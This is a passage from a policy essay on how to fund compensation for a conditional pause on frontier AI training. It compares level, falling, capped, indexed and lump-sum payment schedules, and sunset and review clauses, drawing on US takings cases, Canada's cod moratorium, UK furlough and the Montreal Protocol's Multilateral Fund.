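US courts have faced a version of this problem with land. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it is restrictive enough. Compensation for a permanent ban is fairly simple to calculate. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council*, David Lucas bought two lots for $975,000, and a statute enacted two years later made them worthless. The trial court ordered the state to pay $1,232,387.50, the value of the land plus interest. For a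 temporary ban, courts have to decide what, if anything, the owner has lost.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church of Glendale v. County of Los Angeles* (1987) concerned an interim ban on rebuilding, which the county passed after a flood destroyed a church campground's buildings in 1978. The Court held that if a regulation takes all use of a property, the government must pay for the period the taking was in effect, even if it later repeals the regulation. Its liability is therefore open-ended. But the Court did not decide whether the county had taken anything, and the California courts later concluded that it hadn't.

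Fifteen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) made it much harder for owners to reach that stage. The case concerned a small-scale conditional halt. In 1981 the agency responsible for land around Lake Tahoe banned most building on sensitive plots until it had adopted a permanent plan to protect the lake. A compact between California and Nevada had set deadlines for the plan, but the agency missed them and imposed a stricter ban for the last eight months. Building on much of the land stopped for 32 months in all. An association of landowners and about 400 owners of vacant lots argued that any ban on all economic use, however short, automatically required compensation.

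The Court disagreed, six to three, reasoning that a temporary ban can't make land worthless because "the property will recover value as soon as the prohibition is lifted." The owners wanted to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property that the agency had taken entirely. The majority replied that this view would make every delay in issuing a building permit a total taking, and that courts must look at the owner's whole interest, including the years after the ban. The Court left open that a temporary ban could require payment. It treated duration as one important factor among several and said that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve special skepticism.

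The reasoning works well for land, which lasts. If a plot yields a steady rent forever and the discount rate is 3%, losing 32 months of use costs the owner about 8% of its value. A lower court had also found that the average owner near the lake waited 25 years between buying a lot and building on it. But if a chip has a working life of five years (an illustrative figure), a 32-month ban on using it removes more than half its value, and a five-year ban removes all of it. A legally temporary halt could therefore cause a permanent loss to anyone whose equipment wears out or becomes obsolete before the halt ends.

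Chief Justice Rehnquist's dissent attacked the distinction between temporary and permanent bans. He included the time when a court order continued to block building after the agency adopted its plan, which made the "temporary" ban almost six years long. The "permanent" ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years. Lucas received the full value of his land because his ban had no end date on paper when the trial court ruled, while the Tahoe owners received nothing. The legal label therefore depended on how the rules were written in advance, and the rules of a conditional halt would provide only for a possible end. Rehnquist preferred to compare the ban with a lease. When the US government took over leaseholds during the Second World War, it accepted that it had to pay for them.

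Neither case would oblige one country to compensate another, and the owners of American data centers might not win compensation either. In *First English* the Court left open whether a county could avoid paying by showing that its ban was a safety regulation, and an AI halt would clearly be one. The majority in *Tahoe-Sierra* also worried that having to pay during a moratorium would lead officials to rush their planning or stop using moratoria.

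### The northern cod closure

On July 2, 1992, Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador for two years. The stock of breeding fish had fallen to 1% of its estimated peak, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*. A Government of Canada background paper put the fishery's value to the economy in 1991, already a poor year, at more than $700 million (all amounts for the cod closure are in Canadian dollars). People widely accepted the two-year estimate and expected to be fishing again by the 1994 season, according to the House of Commons' *FISH Committee Report*.

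The government offered income support from the start, through the Northern Cod Adjustment and Recovery Program (NCARP). The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador counted about 28,000 eligible fishers and plant workers. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Economic Impacts of the Cod Moratorium* reports that weekly payments depended on what each person had received in unemployment insurance between 1989 and 1991. It adds that some fishers had put tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars into boats and gear that were suddenly useless. The government also bought back fishing licences from 876 fishers. According to openparliament.ca, Parliament's public accounts committee later reported that NCARP had not fully met the need for financial control and parliamentary approval.

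The cod did not recover in two years. By the winter of 1993–94, government advisers had found that groundfish (cod and other species that live near the seabed) were still declining, and a task force had warned that stocks would not support commercial fishing again before the end of the century. The government extended the closure with no end date, which turned a two-year moratorium into a conditional one. NCARP expired on May 15, 1994, and a larger program, The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS), replaced it the next day. TAGS had a fixed five-year budget of 1.9 billion dollars and covered several closed fisheries across five provinces. It was meant to support its clients and move about half of them into other work.

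The Auditor General of Canada's *The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy*, an audit from 1997, shows how far the forecasts missed:

| | Forecast | Outcome by 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| People eligible | 26,500 | About 40,000 (51% more) |
| Share of the budget for income support | 36% | 76% |
| People leaving by choice | 10% a year | 0.5% in total since 1994 |
| People leaving through licence buybacks and early retirement | 5,400 | 811 |
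| People still in the program in 1999 | 8,500 | 21,722 with eligibility to 1999 |

Much of the overrun came from not knowing who would qualify. Nobody had records of how many days a year people spent fishing for groundfish, or how much of their income came from it. The fisheries department estimated the target population at 31,000 and the employment department at 39,000, and the budget assumed fewer people than either estimate. The rules also covered people who had no connection with the closed fisheries. Officials could check what a processing plant handled but not what each worker did, so anyone laid off by a plant where groundfish made up at least a quarter of the volume could claim, including people who had processed other species.

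The other large error was expecting people to leave. TAGS offered steady payments all year, while the alternative was often a few months of seasonal work followed by unemployment insurance. Median income in the program's first full year was $14,721, almost the same as the $14,668 these people had earned before the closures. Many lived in small, isolated communities with no other employer. The Auditor General of Canada also found that the departments had never tested how the cost would change with the number of claimants or the participation rate, although they knew their assumptions might be wrong.

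A similar mistake would raise the illustrative fund's bill from 36 billion dollars to close to 72 billion. This comparison leaves out people whose eligibility ran out, and AI engineers would find new jobs more easily than fish-plant workers in a Newfoundland village. But the wage payments would have to be low enough to make taking a new job worthwhile, which conflicts with the aim of fully compensating the loss.

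Canada kept the total from rising. An official told a House of Commons committee that the program was heading for a shortfall of 475 million dollars, plus or minus 25 million, about a quarter of the budget. Between January 1995 and July 1996 the government moved money into income support from licence buybacks, retraining and administration. In November 1995 it dropped the rule that claimants had to take part in training or similar activities, and in August 1996 it abandoned all measures to help them into other work. This kept the payments going but cut the spending meant to reduce the number of claimants.

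The money still ran out early. TAGS was due to last until May 1999, but by late 1997 the government expected to make the last payments in August 1998. Human Resources Development Canada, the employment department, had been surveying claimants when the minister announced in July 1996 that the program would be shorter. More people then refused to be interviewed, and those who agreed tended to answer every question negatively, so the researchers stopped the survey. In a speech recorded by openparliament.ca, the speaker conceded that TAGS was "far from a perfect program" but defended the government on the grounds that it had acted in a crisis and under tight budgets, and that more than 40,000 people had received income support when they needed it.

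A fixed budget therefore protected the treasury by shifting the uncertainty onto the recipients, who knew the total but not how long it would last. TAGS spent its 1.9 billion dollars in a little over four years. At that rate, paying for all 32 years of the cod closure would have cost about 14 billion dollars before discounting. Canada would surely have paid less than that, because most claimants would have retired before the closure ended and TAGS also covered other fish. Still, anyone who costed the closure in 1992 at two years of support underestimated it many times over, and the number of claimants was only part of the reason.

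The closure ended on June 26, 2024, when the Government of Canada (2024) reopened the commercial fishery with a Canadian catch limit of 18,000 tonnes. By the government's classification, the stock had been in the "cautious" zone, one step below "healthy", since 2016. Oceans North objected in *Northern Cod Decision Repeats Mistakes of the Past* (2024) that the fish were still far from recovered. In *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), the Government of Canada announced that the stock had reached the healthy zone for the first time since the moratorium, and raised the limit from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. If compensation had been tied to the state of the fish, payments would have ended in 2016 under a criterion of "cautious" and ten years later, in 2026, under a criterion of "healthy".

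## Payments that fall, rise or are made once

If the illustrative fund pays 10 billion dollars a year until the halt ends, its expected cost is about 72 billion dollars and it bears all the risk of a long halt. It could instead reduce the payment each year, stop paying after a set number of years, or pay the whole claim on the first day. All three options limit the funder's cost in a long halt but leave more of the loss with the recipients. Leaving them with more of the loss is reasonable when losses shrink as the halt goes on, but much less reasonable when losses grow.

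### Five schedules compared

The table below uses the same invented figures as before: a 3% discount rate and even odds that the termination rate is 0.5 or 0.05 a year. The falling schedule starts at 10 billion dollars a year and declines continuously at 20% a year, to 8.2 billion after one year, 3.7 billion after five and 1.4 billion after ten. The indexed schedule follows losses that grow by 5% a year. The buyout is a single payment on the first day, equal to the expected cost of level payments.

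| Schedule (illustrative, billions of dollars) | Fast case | Slow case | Expected present value | Most it could pay, before discounting | Who bears the risk of a long halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 18.9 | 125 | 72 | No limit | The funder |
| Level, ten-year cap | 18.8 | 69 | 44 | 100 | The funder for ten years, then the recipients |
| Falling by 20% a year | 13.7 | 35.7 | 25 | 50 | Mostly the recipients, if their losses don't fall too |
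| Indexed to losses growing by 5% a year | 20.8 | 333 | 177 | No limit | The funder, more heavily each year |
| Single buyout | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | The recipients, from the first day |

The slow case costs 6.6 times as much as the fast one with level payments, but only 2.6 times as much with falling payments. The rate of decline, 0.2, is added to the discount rate and the termination rate in the denominator of the present-value formula, so the fast case costs 10/0.73 instead of 10/0.53, and the slow case costs 10/0.28 instead of 10/0.08. This increases the fast case's denominator modestly but more than triples the slow case's. The advisers' disagreement about how hard the research is therefore has much less effect on the fund's expected bill. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from the fast case to the slow one raises the bill by 2.2 billion dollars, compared with 10.6 billion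 under level payments.

The expected cost of the fund's remaining payments would fall rather than rise as the halt goes on, from 25 billion dollars at the start to about 12 billion after five years, because the payment shrinks faster than the halt's expected remaining length grows.

Most of the saving, though, comes from paying the recipients less. For the falling schedule to be worth the same 72 billion dollars on average, it would have to start at 29 billion a year. It would then cost 40 billion in the fast case and 104 billion in the slow one, and could never pay out more than 146 billion in total. The funder would still have a maximum and a narrower range of costs, but would need almost three times as much money in the first year.

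A ten-year cap also gives the funder a maximum, and recipients get their full payment until the cap is reached. The illustrative halt has a 31% chance of outlasting the cap, in which case the payment drops from 10 billion to zero at once unless someone renews it.

### The case for a decline

A falling payment suits equipment that ages. Suppose again that a state's companies own idle equipment worth 50 billion dollars, and that it loses value continuously at 20% a year. The loss starts at 10 billion a year and shrinks at the same 20% rate, which is the falling schedule in the table. If the halt ends after three years, the fund has paid about 23 billion and the owners still have equipment worth 27 billion. If it never ends, they eventually receive the full 50 billion. Either way, the payments cover the owners' loss, apart from interest on the money tied up. For this kind of loss, a falling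 schedule doesn't shift any of the risk of a long halt onto the recipients, and a level payment would overpay them.

Workers and computing power can also move to permitted uses, as some of Anthropic's technical staff did during its delay. Companies know much better than a fund how quickly they can reorganize, and a level payment gives them little reason to hurry, as Canada found with its fishery workers. If the payment falls each year, waiting costs them more as time passes.

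The rate at which payments fall is hard to choose because the fund would have to set it before anyone knew how much computing power inference and safety research could use. If the fund sets the rate at 20% a year and companies can find new uses for only 5% of their idle capacity a year, they aren't compensated for the difference.

### What unemployment insurance theory shows

Economists have studied a similar trade-off in unemployment benefits. A government insures people against being out of work for an unknown length of time, which they might shorten by looking harder for a job. In *The Optimal Payment of Unemployment Insurance Benefits over Time*, Shavell and Weiss (1979) asked how to spread a fixed budget over that time so that a newly unemployed person would be as well off as possible.

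They began with people who have no savings and cannot borrow. If these people cannot affect their chance of finding a job, benefits should stay level, because an extra dollar is worth most when income is lowest, and uneven payments would make income lower than necessary in some periods. If they can affect their chances and the government doesn't monitor them, benefits should fall each period and approach zero without reaching it.

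The argument for declining payments starts from two successive payments that are equal. Moving a small amount from the later payment to the earlier one barely weakens the person's insurance, since a dollar is worth about the same to them in both periods. But it makes staying unemployed less attractive, so the person searches harder or accepts a lower wage, and the expected cost to the government falls. If the government can monitor the search, it doesn't need this incentive, and benefits should be level again.

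Shavell and Weiss also worked out an example in which a falling schedule left workers as well off as the existing benefit of 60% of their wages but cost 16% less. Payments were higher than the existing benefit early in the spell of unemployment and lower after the sixth week. Average unemployment was only about 1% shorter.

In *Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (1997), Hugo Hopenhayn and Juan Pablo Nicolini let the government also tax people's wages once they find work. Benefits still fall the longer someone is unemployed, and the later tax is higher for people who were unemployed longer. A compensation fund could copy this by asking recipients to repay something from their AI revenues after a halt, but they would then owe more after a longer halt.

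Falling payments would make little sense for most states, because they can't end a halt by trying harder. By Shavell and Weiss's reasoning, someone with no influence over the ending should receive level payments. The United States and China might be exceptions, since under the MIRI draft either could keep the restrictions in force. A state can, however, influence how much of its equipment and workforce stays idle. The incentive argument applies only to that part of its claim, and only if the fund can't see what the chips and staff are doing. Most serious proposals for a halt depend on inspectors who could see at least the chips.

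States can also save and borrow, unlike the people in the models above. When Shavell and Weiss allowed saving and borrowing but gave people no influence over when their unemployment ended, the best schedule paid nothing at first, because people could live on their own money for a while, and then rose to a constant level. With both savings and influence, they could solve only a two-period version and found no simple rule. Shimer and Werning's *Liquidity and Insurance for the Unemployed* (2008) studies workers who consider job offers one at a time and have free access to a safe asset. It finds that the best benefit is constant or nearly so, and that more elaborate schedules add very little. Rich states have roughly the same freedom to save and borrow as those workers. A poorer state that had counted on growth from better AI might find it much harder to borrow against that growth once the halt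 began.

The models described so far also treat recipients as alike. *Rising UI Benefits over Time* (Blumkin and Sadka, 2008) shows that when recipients differ, an efficient system may need several payment schedules, some falling and some rising. That seems likely to hold for a fund whose claimants include a chip exporter and a country with no AI industry.

Even for unemployed people, the best evidence doesn't clearly favour payments that fall over time. *The Optimal Timing of Unemployment Benefits* (Kolsrud, Landais and colleagues, 2018) used Swedish records from 1999 to 2007, when benefits were level throughout the spell, and compared people on either side of benefit caps that changed with the length of unemployment. Higher benefits lengthened unemployment, but benefits paid early in the spell had a larger effect than those paid later. Household spending was 4.4% below its earlier level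 in the first 20 weeks and 9.1% below it for people unemployed longer, so late benefits were also worth more to recipients. The paper concluded that Swedish benefits were too generous overall, but that the first cuts should come early in the spell, and that a rising schedule might have been better than a level one.

This work offers little support for cutting a state's whole compensation every year to create an incentive. The stronger reason to reduce payments is that some of the losses shrink over time.

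### When losses grow

Forgone benefits, by contrast, grow over time. Suppose a state's loss starts at 10 billion dollars a year and grows by 5% a year because the models it could have had keep improving. After five years the loss is 12.8 billion dollars a year. A level payment of 10 billion dollars covers 78% of it, while the falling schedule covers 29%. After ten years the level payment covers 61% and the falling schedule 8%. Under the falling schedule, payments would shrink as losses grew, which is one argument for using rising payments to keep parties in the agreement.

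An indexed schedule would cover the growing loss in full, but the funder would bear two risks, because neither the length of the halt nor the growth of the losses is known. Someone would also have to measure the loss every year.

A fund could instead give each kind of loss its own schedule. For example, $6 billion of the first year's $10 billion might cover ageing equipment and fall by 20% a year, while the other $4 billion covers continuing losses and stays level. The expected bill is then about $44 billion, the same as with a ten-year cap, but payments never stop suddenly during the halt, and recipients get at least $4 billion a year for as long as it lasts. The funder's total liability is no longer capped, however, because the level payments last as long as the halt. The funder also has to persuade claimants to accept the split, and each claimant would have a reason to classify as much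 of its loss as possible as continuing.

### Paying once

In a buyout, the fund pays 72 billion dollars on the first day and owes nothing more. This would cover about eight years of level payments. If the halt ends after two years, level payments would have cost 19 billion in present value, so the recipients keep about 53 billion extra. If it lasts thirty, level payments would have been worth 198 billion, so the recipients are 126 billion short. The halt will probably end within eight years, and the fund will then appear to have overpaid, even though the price was right on average.

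A buyout also requires both sides to agree on the odds. A funder convinced of the fast case expects level payments to cost 19 billion dollars and won't offer much more, while a state convinced of the slow case expects them to be worth 125 billion and won't accept much less. No buyout price would be acceptable to both, but they could still agree on 10 billion a year, because both would be willing to wait and see which case was right.

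A repayment clause would deal with the windfall by treating the buyout as payment in advance. The recipient would earn 10 billion dollars for each year of the halt and, when the halt ended, would return whatever it had not yet earned, with interest. If the halt ended after two years, the recipient would owe the fund about 56 billion dollars.

Refunding the unearned money makes the buyout much less valuable to the recipient. The fund gets money back after a short halt but pays nothing extra after a long one, so the expected net payment drops from 72 billion to about 39 billion. The recipient in effect gets level payments capped at eight years. A fully refundable buyout would be worth as much as uncapped level payments only if the fund paid 333 billion at the start, the cost of funding 10 billion a year forever. If the clause returned only half of the unearned money, the expected net payment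 would be halfway between 72 and 39 billion.

Collecting the money might be harder than calculating how much is owed. A government could have spent the money by the time the halt ended, and under the clause it would owe the most if the halt ended early.

### The UK furlough scheme

The UK government made payments that fell over time during the COVID-19 pandemic, when nobody knew how long restrictions on work would last. Its Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, usually called furlough, initially paid 80% of the wages of employees who had been sent home, up to 2,500 pounds a month. In March 2020 the finance minister, Rishi Sunak, promised to keep the scheme open "initially for at least three months" and to extend it if necessary (*The Chancellor Rishi Sunak provides an updated statement on coronavirus*). He set no limit on its funding, so the government's liability was open-ended.

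The UK government extended its furlough scheme six times. *Chancellor extends furlough scheme to end of June* announced the first extension, of one month, and *Chancellor extends furlough scheme until October* (2020) added four more months. On 31 October, the day the scheme was due to end, the prime minister announced a new lockdown and extended the scheme again. Later announcements moved the end to March, then April and finally September 2021, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The scheme was planned for three months but ran for 19, counting from the first wages it covered.

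The state's share of wages changed five times, as the National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022) records:

| Period | Paid by the state | Minimum paid by the employer |
|---|---|---|
| March to August 2020 | 80% | Nothing |
| September 2020 | 70% | 10% |
| October 2020 | 60% | 20% |
| November 2020 to June 2021 | 80% | Nothing |
| July 2021 | 70% | 10% |
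| August and September 2021 | 60% | 20% |

Workers below the cap still received 80% of their usual pay for the hours they didn't work. When the state's share fell, the employer had to pay the difference, so the extra cost went to the party that could call people back to work. (From August 2020 employers also had to pay pension contributions and payroll taxes for staff at home.)

The first decline lasted only two months. The government had prepared a more targeted replacement, the Job Support Scheme, to start on 1 November 2020. When the new lockdown came, it dropped that plan and raised its share of wages from 60% back to 80%.

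The UK's Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme cost 68.9 billion pounds after repayments, according to the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. Final figures from HMRC, the tax authority, show claims of 70.0 billion pounds before voluntary repayments, for 11.7 million jobs at 1.3 million employers (*Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme statistics*, 2021). The number of jobs on furlough peaked at 8.9 million in May 2020, fell to 2.4 million by the end of October and rose to 5.1 million in January 2021.

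*Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (National Audit Office, 2020) reported that in October 2020, when the scheme was due to close, official forecasters expected claims to total 54.5 billion pounds. The National Audit Office's later figures imply that spending to the end of that month was only about 43 billion. The forecasters had overestimated the cost of the first eight months, but the final bill was more than a quarter above their total because the scheme ran for another eleven months.

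It is hard to tell how much the second taper helped get people back to work. According to the National Audit Office, the share of eligible employees on furlough fell by 55% in the three months before the taper began in July 2021 and by 39% in the three months after. The slower fall doesn't show that the taper failed, because the jobs still on furlough by July were probably the hardest to restart. But the economy was reopening throughout, and the faster fall before the taper suggests that reopening was the main reason people went back to work. The government had chosen a taper partly because it was simpler than working out which firms needed help. Its officials found no other country that had used one.

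*The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023), by HM Treasury and HMRC, estimated that furlough had directly protected about 4 million jobs and returned about £4 in social benefits for every £1 of social cost. It put payments to employers who may not have needed the money at £3.3 billion, and error and fraud at £3.5 billion. The two departments had run the scheme and were judging their own work, though outside reviewers checked a draft. The National Audit Office agreed that furlough had prevented millions of job losses, but thought the departments could have done more to avoid paying people who didn't need support.

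The watchdog's main evidence came from a sister scheme for self-employed people, which in July 2021 began to base its grants on how much turnover a claimant had lost. People whose turnover had fallen by at least 30% could claim 80% of their usual profits, and everyone else could claim 30%. Claims dropped sharply, saving up to 2.5 billion pounds, although the reopening accounted for some of that. The departments estimated that the test added 170 to 200 million pounds of error and fraud. An AI compensation fund could avoid guessing a rate of decline in advance by testing claims for idle equipment and lost wages in a similar way, but no comparable test exists for forgone benefits.

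Furlough also offers a little evidence about recovering payments. According to HM Treasury and HMRC, employers reported or returned more than £1 billion without prompting, either because they had claimed too much or because they no longer needed the money. That was only about 1.5% of what the scheme paid out, and these were companies dealing with their own tax authority.

The UK's furlough scheme was still supporting 1.16 million jobs when it closed, but closing it had very little effect on unemployment. By then most of the restrictions had gone and people had work to return to. A falling schedule for an AI halt would cut payments while the restriction was still fully in force. When the UK faced that situation in November 2020, it reversed the cut within days.

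A funder that chooses a falling schedule because it costs less should allow for the possibility that it will later give in and restore full payments. Suppose the illustrative fund let its payments fall for five years, then returned to the full 10 billion dollars a year if the halt was still running. Its expected bill at the outset would be about 63 billion dollars, much closer to the 72 billion for level payments than to the 25 billion it had budgeted.

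## Sunset clauses and periodic review

A funder that doubts it could keep to a falling schedule might instead promise full payments for a few years and decide later whether to continue. It could use a sunset clause, which ends a restriction or a payment on a set date unless it is renewed, or a periodic review, a scheduled decision on whether to continue, change or end the arrangement. Both limit what the funder promises at signing, but neither reduces the cost of a long halt. If the illustrative fund promises its 10 billion dollars a year for only five years, the promise covers about 29 billion of the 72 billion dollars of expected cost, and somebody still has to bear the other 43 billion.

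### Which obligation ends

A sunset clause can end the halt, the payments or both.

| What lapses after five years unless renewed | If the end criteria are still unmet | Who bears the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Training stays stopped and payments continue | The funder |
| Only the payments | Training stays stopped without compensation | The recipients |
| Only the halt | Training may resume, and any payments promised for longer continue | The public, which faces the danger the halt was meant to prevent, and the funder |
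| Both | Training may resume and payments stop | The public |

Payments can end while the pause continues, as happened to Newfoundland's fishery workers under their own restrictions when their support program ran out. This arrangement costs the funder the least, and recipients should discount the promise of compensation to reflect that.

A halt with a sunset clause is no longer a conditional halt, because training may resume on a set date or when researchers meet the criteria, whichever comes first. On the invented odds used so far, a five-year date has a 43% chance of coming first. That date would cap what the funder owes at 50 billion dollars, but it would defeat the halt's purpose in the cases where safety research is hardest. The race might also resume at a faster pace than before the halt, since on Gan's assumptions a rival's catch-up time shrinks while computing power grows.

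If the halt and the compensation lapse together, recipients are better protected than under separate sunset clauses, because a funder can't stop paying and keep the halt. But a legislature that refused the money, perhaps over an unrelated budget dispute, would then also end the halt.

### If nobody can agree

A review needs a default for when the members fail to reach a decision. Either the pause continues unless they end it, or it ends unless they renew it. When decisions need unanimity, the default matters a great deal. Suppose two powers must agree, and at each review each has an independent 90% chance of wanting to continue (an invented figure). The pause has an 81% chance of surviving a review if it ends unless both renew it, and a 99% chance if it continues unless both end it. The chances of surviving three reviews are 53% and 97%, respectively.

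A halt that continues by default is less secure than this suggests, because a power that loses the argument can still withdraw. But this does show how easily one reluctant member could end a halt that needs unanimous renewal. MIRI's draft treaty continues by default, with reviews every three years, while Amodei's proposed waiting period before developers use a new model would lapse unless an agency extended it.

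The halt and the payments don't need the same default. A treaty could keep the halt in force until its members end it, but require a new vote for each round of payments. That would protect the halt but weaken the recipients' position, because the funder could stop paying by doing nothing. As a compromise, payments could continue at the old rate for a year or two after a missed decision. The funder would have to state the maximum length of this extension, or its liability would be open-ended again.

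### Costing a five-year promise

For a term of *T* years, and with the same symbols as before, the expected present value of the payments is

*c* × (1 − e^(−(*r* + *λ*)*T*)) / (*r* + *λ*)

With *T* = 5 and the same 3% discount rate, the illustrative fund's promise costs 17.5 billion dollars in the fast case and 41.2 billion in the slow one. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected cost is about 29 billion.

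The remaining 43 billion comes from halts that outlast the term. The halt has a 43% chance of reaching year five, when the payments still to come would have an expected cost of 115 billion dollars. Multiplying 115 billion by 43%, and by 0.86 to discount it over five years, gives about 43 billion. (That the percentage and the sum are both 43 is a coincidence.)

If the fund works in successive five-year terms, the bill divides up as follows:

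| Term | Chance the halt is still running when it starts | Expected cost seen from the first day | Expected cost of the term when funders vote on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0–5 | 100% | 29 billion dollars | 29 billion dollars |
| Years 5–10 | 43% | 14 billion | 39 billion |
| Years 10–15 | 31% | 9 billion | 41 billion |
| Years 15–20 | 24% | 6 billion | 41 billion |
| All later terms | 18% | 13 billion | Depends on the term |

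The increase in the last column is awkward for a finance minister. A parliament that approved 29 billion dollars for the first term would have to approve 39 billion for the next. The yearly payment would be the same, but the pause would be more likely to last the full five years.

If recipients lose 10 billion dollars a year, their expected total loss is 72 billion, and the review clause affects only how much of it the funder pays. If the funder has a 90% chance of renewing each term, and payments stop for good after a refusal, the funder can expect to pay 61 billion and the recipients to bear 11 billion. At 80% the split is 54 to 18, and at 50% it is 40 to 32. If a funder reports a liability of 29 billion but tells recipients they can expect payment until the pause ends, one of those statements is wrong.

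Reviews can still save money when the original payments were wrong. For example, a scheduled review could have tightened the loose eligibility rules of Canada's groundfish program. After five years, an AI fund would have records of how much idle equipment companies had sold or reused, and could stop paying for losses that had ended. Reviews do not reduce the cost of a pause that is long because the research is hard.

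### Softening the cut-off

A wind-down payment is a preset final payment owed when compensation stops before the halt does. Suppose the illustrative fund promises to pay 10 billion dollars, one year's compensation, if it doesn't renew at year five. The fund would owe this only if the halt was still running then, so if it were certain not to renew, the promise would add about 3.7 billion dollars to the expected cost as valued on the first day. To guarantee payment, the fund could put 8.6 billion dollars into a reserve at the start and take the money back if the halt ended before year five.

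How much this helps depends on whether the loss is fixed or continuing. In the earlier example of 50 billion dollars of idle equipment, five years of payments at 10 billion dollars a year would leave a balance of about 4 billion, which a wind-down payment could settle completely. If the loss continues at 10 billion a year, then after five years the recipients would expect to lose another 115 billion, and a final payment of 10 billion would cover less than a tenth of that.

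The final payment also makes it less attractive for the fund to refuse renewal. By not renewing, the fund avoids a term with an expected cost of 39 billion dollars, but it would save only 29 billion if it then owed a final payment of 10 billion. That payment should probably be smaller than the value of another term, or recipients would be better off if the fund did not renew.

A notice period keeps payments going while recipients adjust. A state could use the time to move staff, sell equipment or look for another funder. If the fund must keep paying for two years after deciding to stop, the expected cost, estimated on the first day, rises by about 6.6 billion dollars. This is less than two full years of payments because the halt might end before the five years are up or during the notice period. The 12 months' notice in the MIRI draft applies to leaving the agreement, so a compensation scheme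 would need its own notice period for ending payments.

Restrictions can also make exceptions for equipment already in use. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, developing countries must stop producing and consuming refrigerants called HCFCs by 2030. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes a "servicing tail" that lets them continue until 2040 at a yearly average of 2.5% of their 2009–2010 levels, but only to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. This keeps working equipment from becoming useless as soon as the 2030 deadline passes. A halt could similarly let owners use existing chips for permitted work until they wear out, leaving the fund fewer losses to compensate when its payments stopped.

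### How long a term should be

A shorter term limits the funder's exposure but requires more renewals, each of which might fail. The table again uses the invented 90% chance of renewal and assumes that payments never resume after a refusal.

| Length of each term | Expected cost promised at the start | Average number of renewals a full halt would need | Expected payments over the whole halt |
|---|---|---|---|
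| 1 year | 9 billion dollars | 10.5 | 37 billion dollars |
| 3 years | 21 billion | 3.2 | 55 billion |
| 5 years | 29 billion | 1.8 | 61 billion |
| 10 years | 44 billion | 0.8 | 67 billion |

With yearly reviews, recipients would expect only about half the value of a promise to pay until the pause ends, even if each renewal had a 90% chance of succeeding. Funders might find one more year easier to approve than five, so 90% could be too low for short terms. Recipients would still find it hard to borrow against or plan around money that a legislature could withdraw within a year.

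Each renewal also reopens old disputes. The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, began preparing its 2028–2031 replenishment at a board meeting in mid-2026. *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles* (Chatterjee, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that members argued mainly over calls by developed countries to expand the list of contributors. They had not yet settled how much contributors should pay.

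Long commitments can slow the first negotiation. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) examined a random sample of agreements and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. The study's theory is that governments hold out longer for a good deal when they will have to live with it longer. The comparison doesn't prove that an end date would speed up any particular negotiation, because states may save permanent agreements for harder subjects. But if delay is dangerous, as supporters of a halt believe, a five-year payment deal signed soon could be worth more than a permanent one signed much later.

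### Why states limit their agreements

The main theory of these choices comes from the political scientist Barbara Koremenos. Her *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models two states that expect to gain from an agreement but don't know how the gains will be divided. They settle on a division that reflects their bargaining power, then learn from experience how the agreement actually distributes the gains. In the simplest version, they choose between one two-period agreement and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation between them to correct the division.

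The more uncertain states are about the division of gains, the more a limited term is worth to them. Noise, Koremenos's term for variation in results that the agreement didn't cause, reduces that value because it limits what states can learn before they renegotiate. If a member's economy does badly for unrelated reasons, for example, it is hard to tell whether the agreement gave that member a poor deal.

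Some compensation payments should arguably be reviewed periodically and others left alone. Auditors can check claims for idle equipment and lost wages, so a review of those would have good evidence. Forgone benefits are much harder to measure, because a state's growth also depends on wars, interest rates and elections. The parties might learn very little from reviewing that part of a claim, and the new figure would mostly reflect their bargaining power at the time.

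The model is also limited here because it covers states' uncertainty about how an agreement divides the gains, not uncertainty about how long a fund must pay. Five years of experience might settle many questions about the yearly loss without showing when the research will succeed.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) treats a limited term as insurance against events that nobody can control. Koremenos predicts that states will limit an agreement's term more often when uncertainty is high and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when doing so has greater drawbacks. These predictions held up well when she tested them on a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security.

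According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, a chapter from Koremenos's later book, the typical international agreement in her sample has a finite duration, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones. States can renegotiate when a term ends. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, for example, set export quotas for a limited time, and members changed how the quotas were distributed in 1968, 1976 and 1983.

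These findings describe how states write agreements, so they are weaker evidence about which designs work. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate, as well as uncertainty, significantly influences the length they choose. A halt agreed between two rivals with few shared institutions could therefore have a different term from one negotiated inside an established treaty.

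### The Multilateral Fund's three-year budgets

The Montreal Protocol has the closest working example of periodically reviewed compensation. Its Multilateral Fund, created in 1991, pays developing countries' extra costs of giving up the controlled chemicals. Every three years, an expert panel estimates how much these countries need, and the treaty's parties agree on contributions for the next period. The restrictions follow a separate schedule and don't lapse if the money falls short.

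The Multilateral Fund's first budget, for 1991–1993, was 160 million dollars. Each of the next ten was between 450 and 573 million, and the budget for 2024–2026 was 965 million. No donor had to promise anything like the total in 1991, which is about 6.2 billion dollars if unspent money is counted again each time the parties carried it forward.

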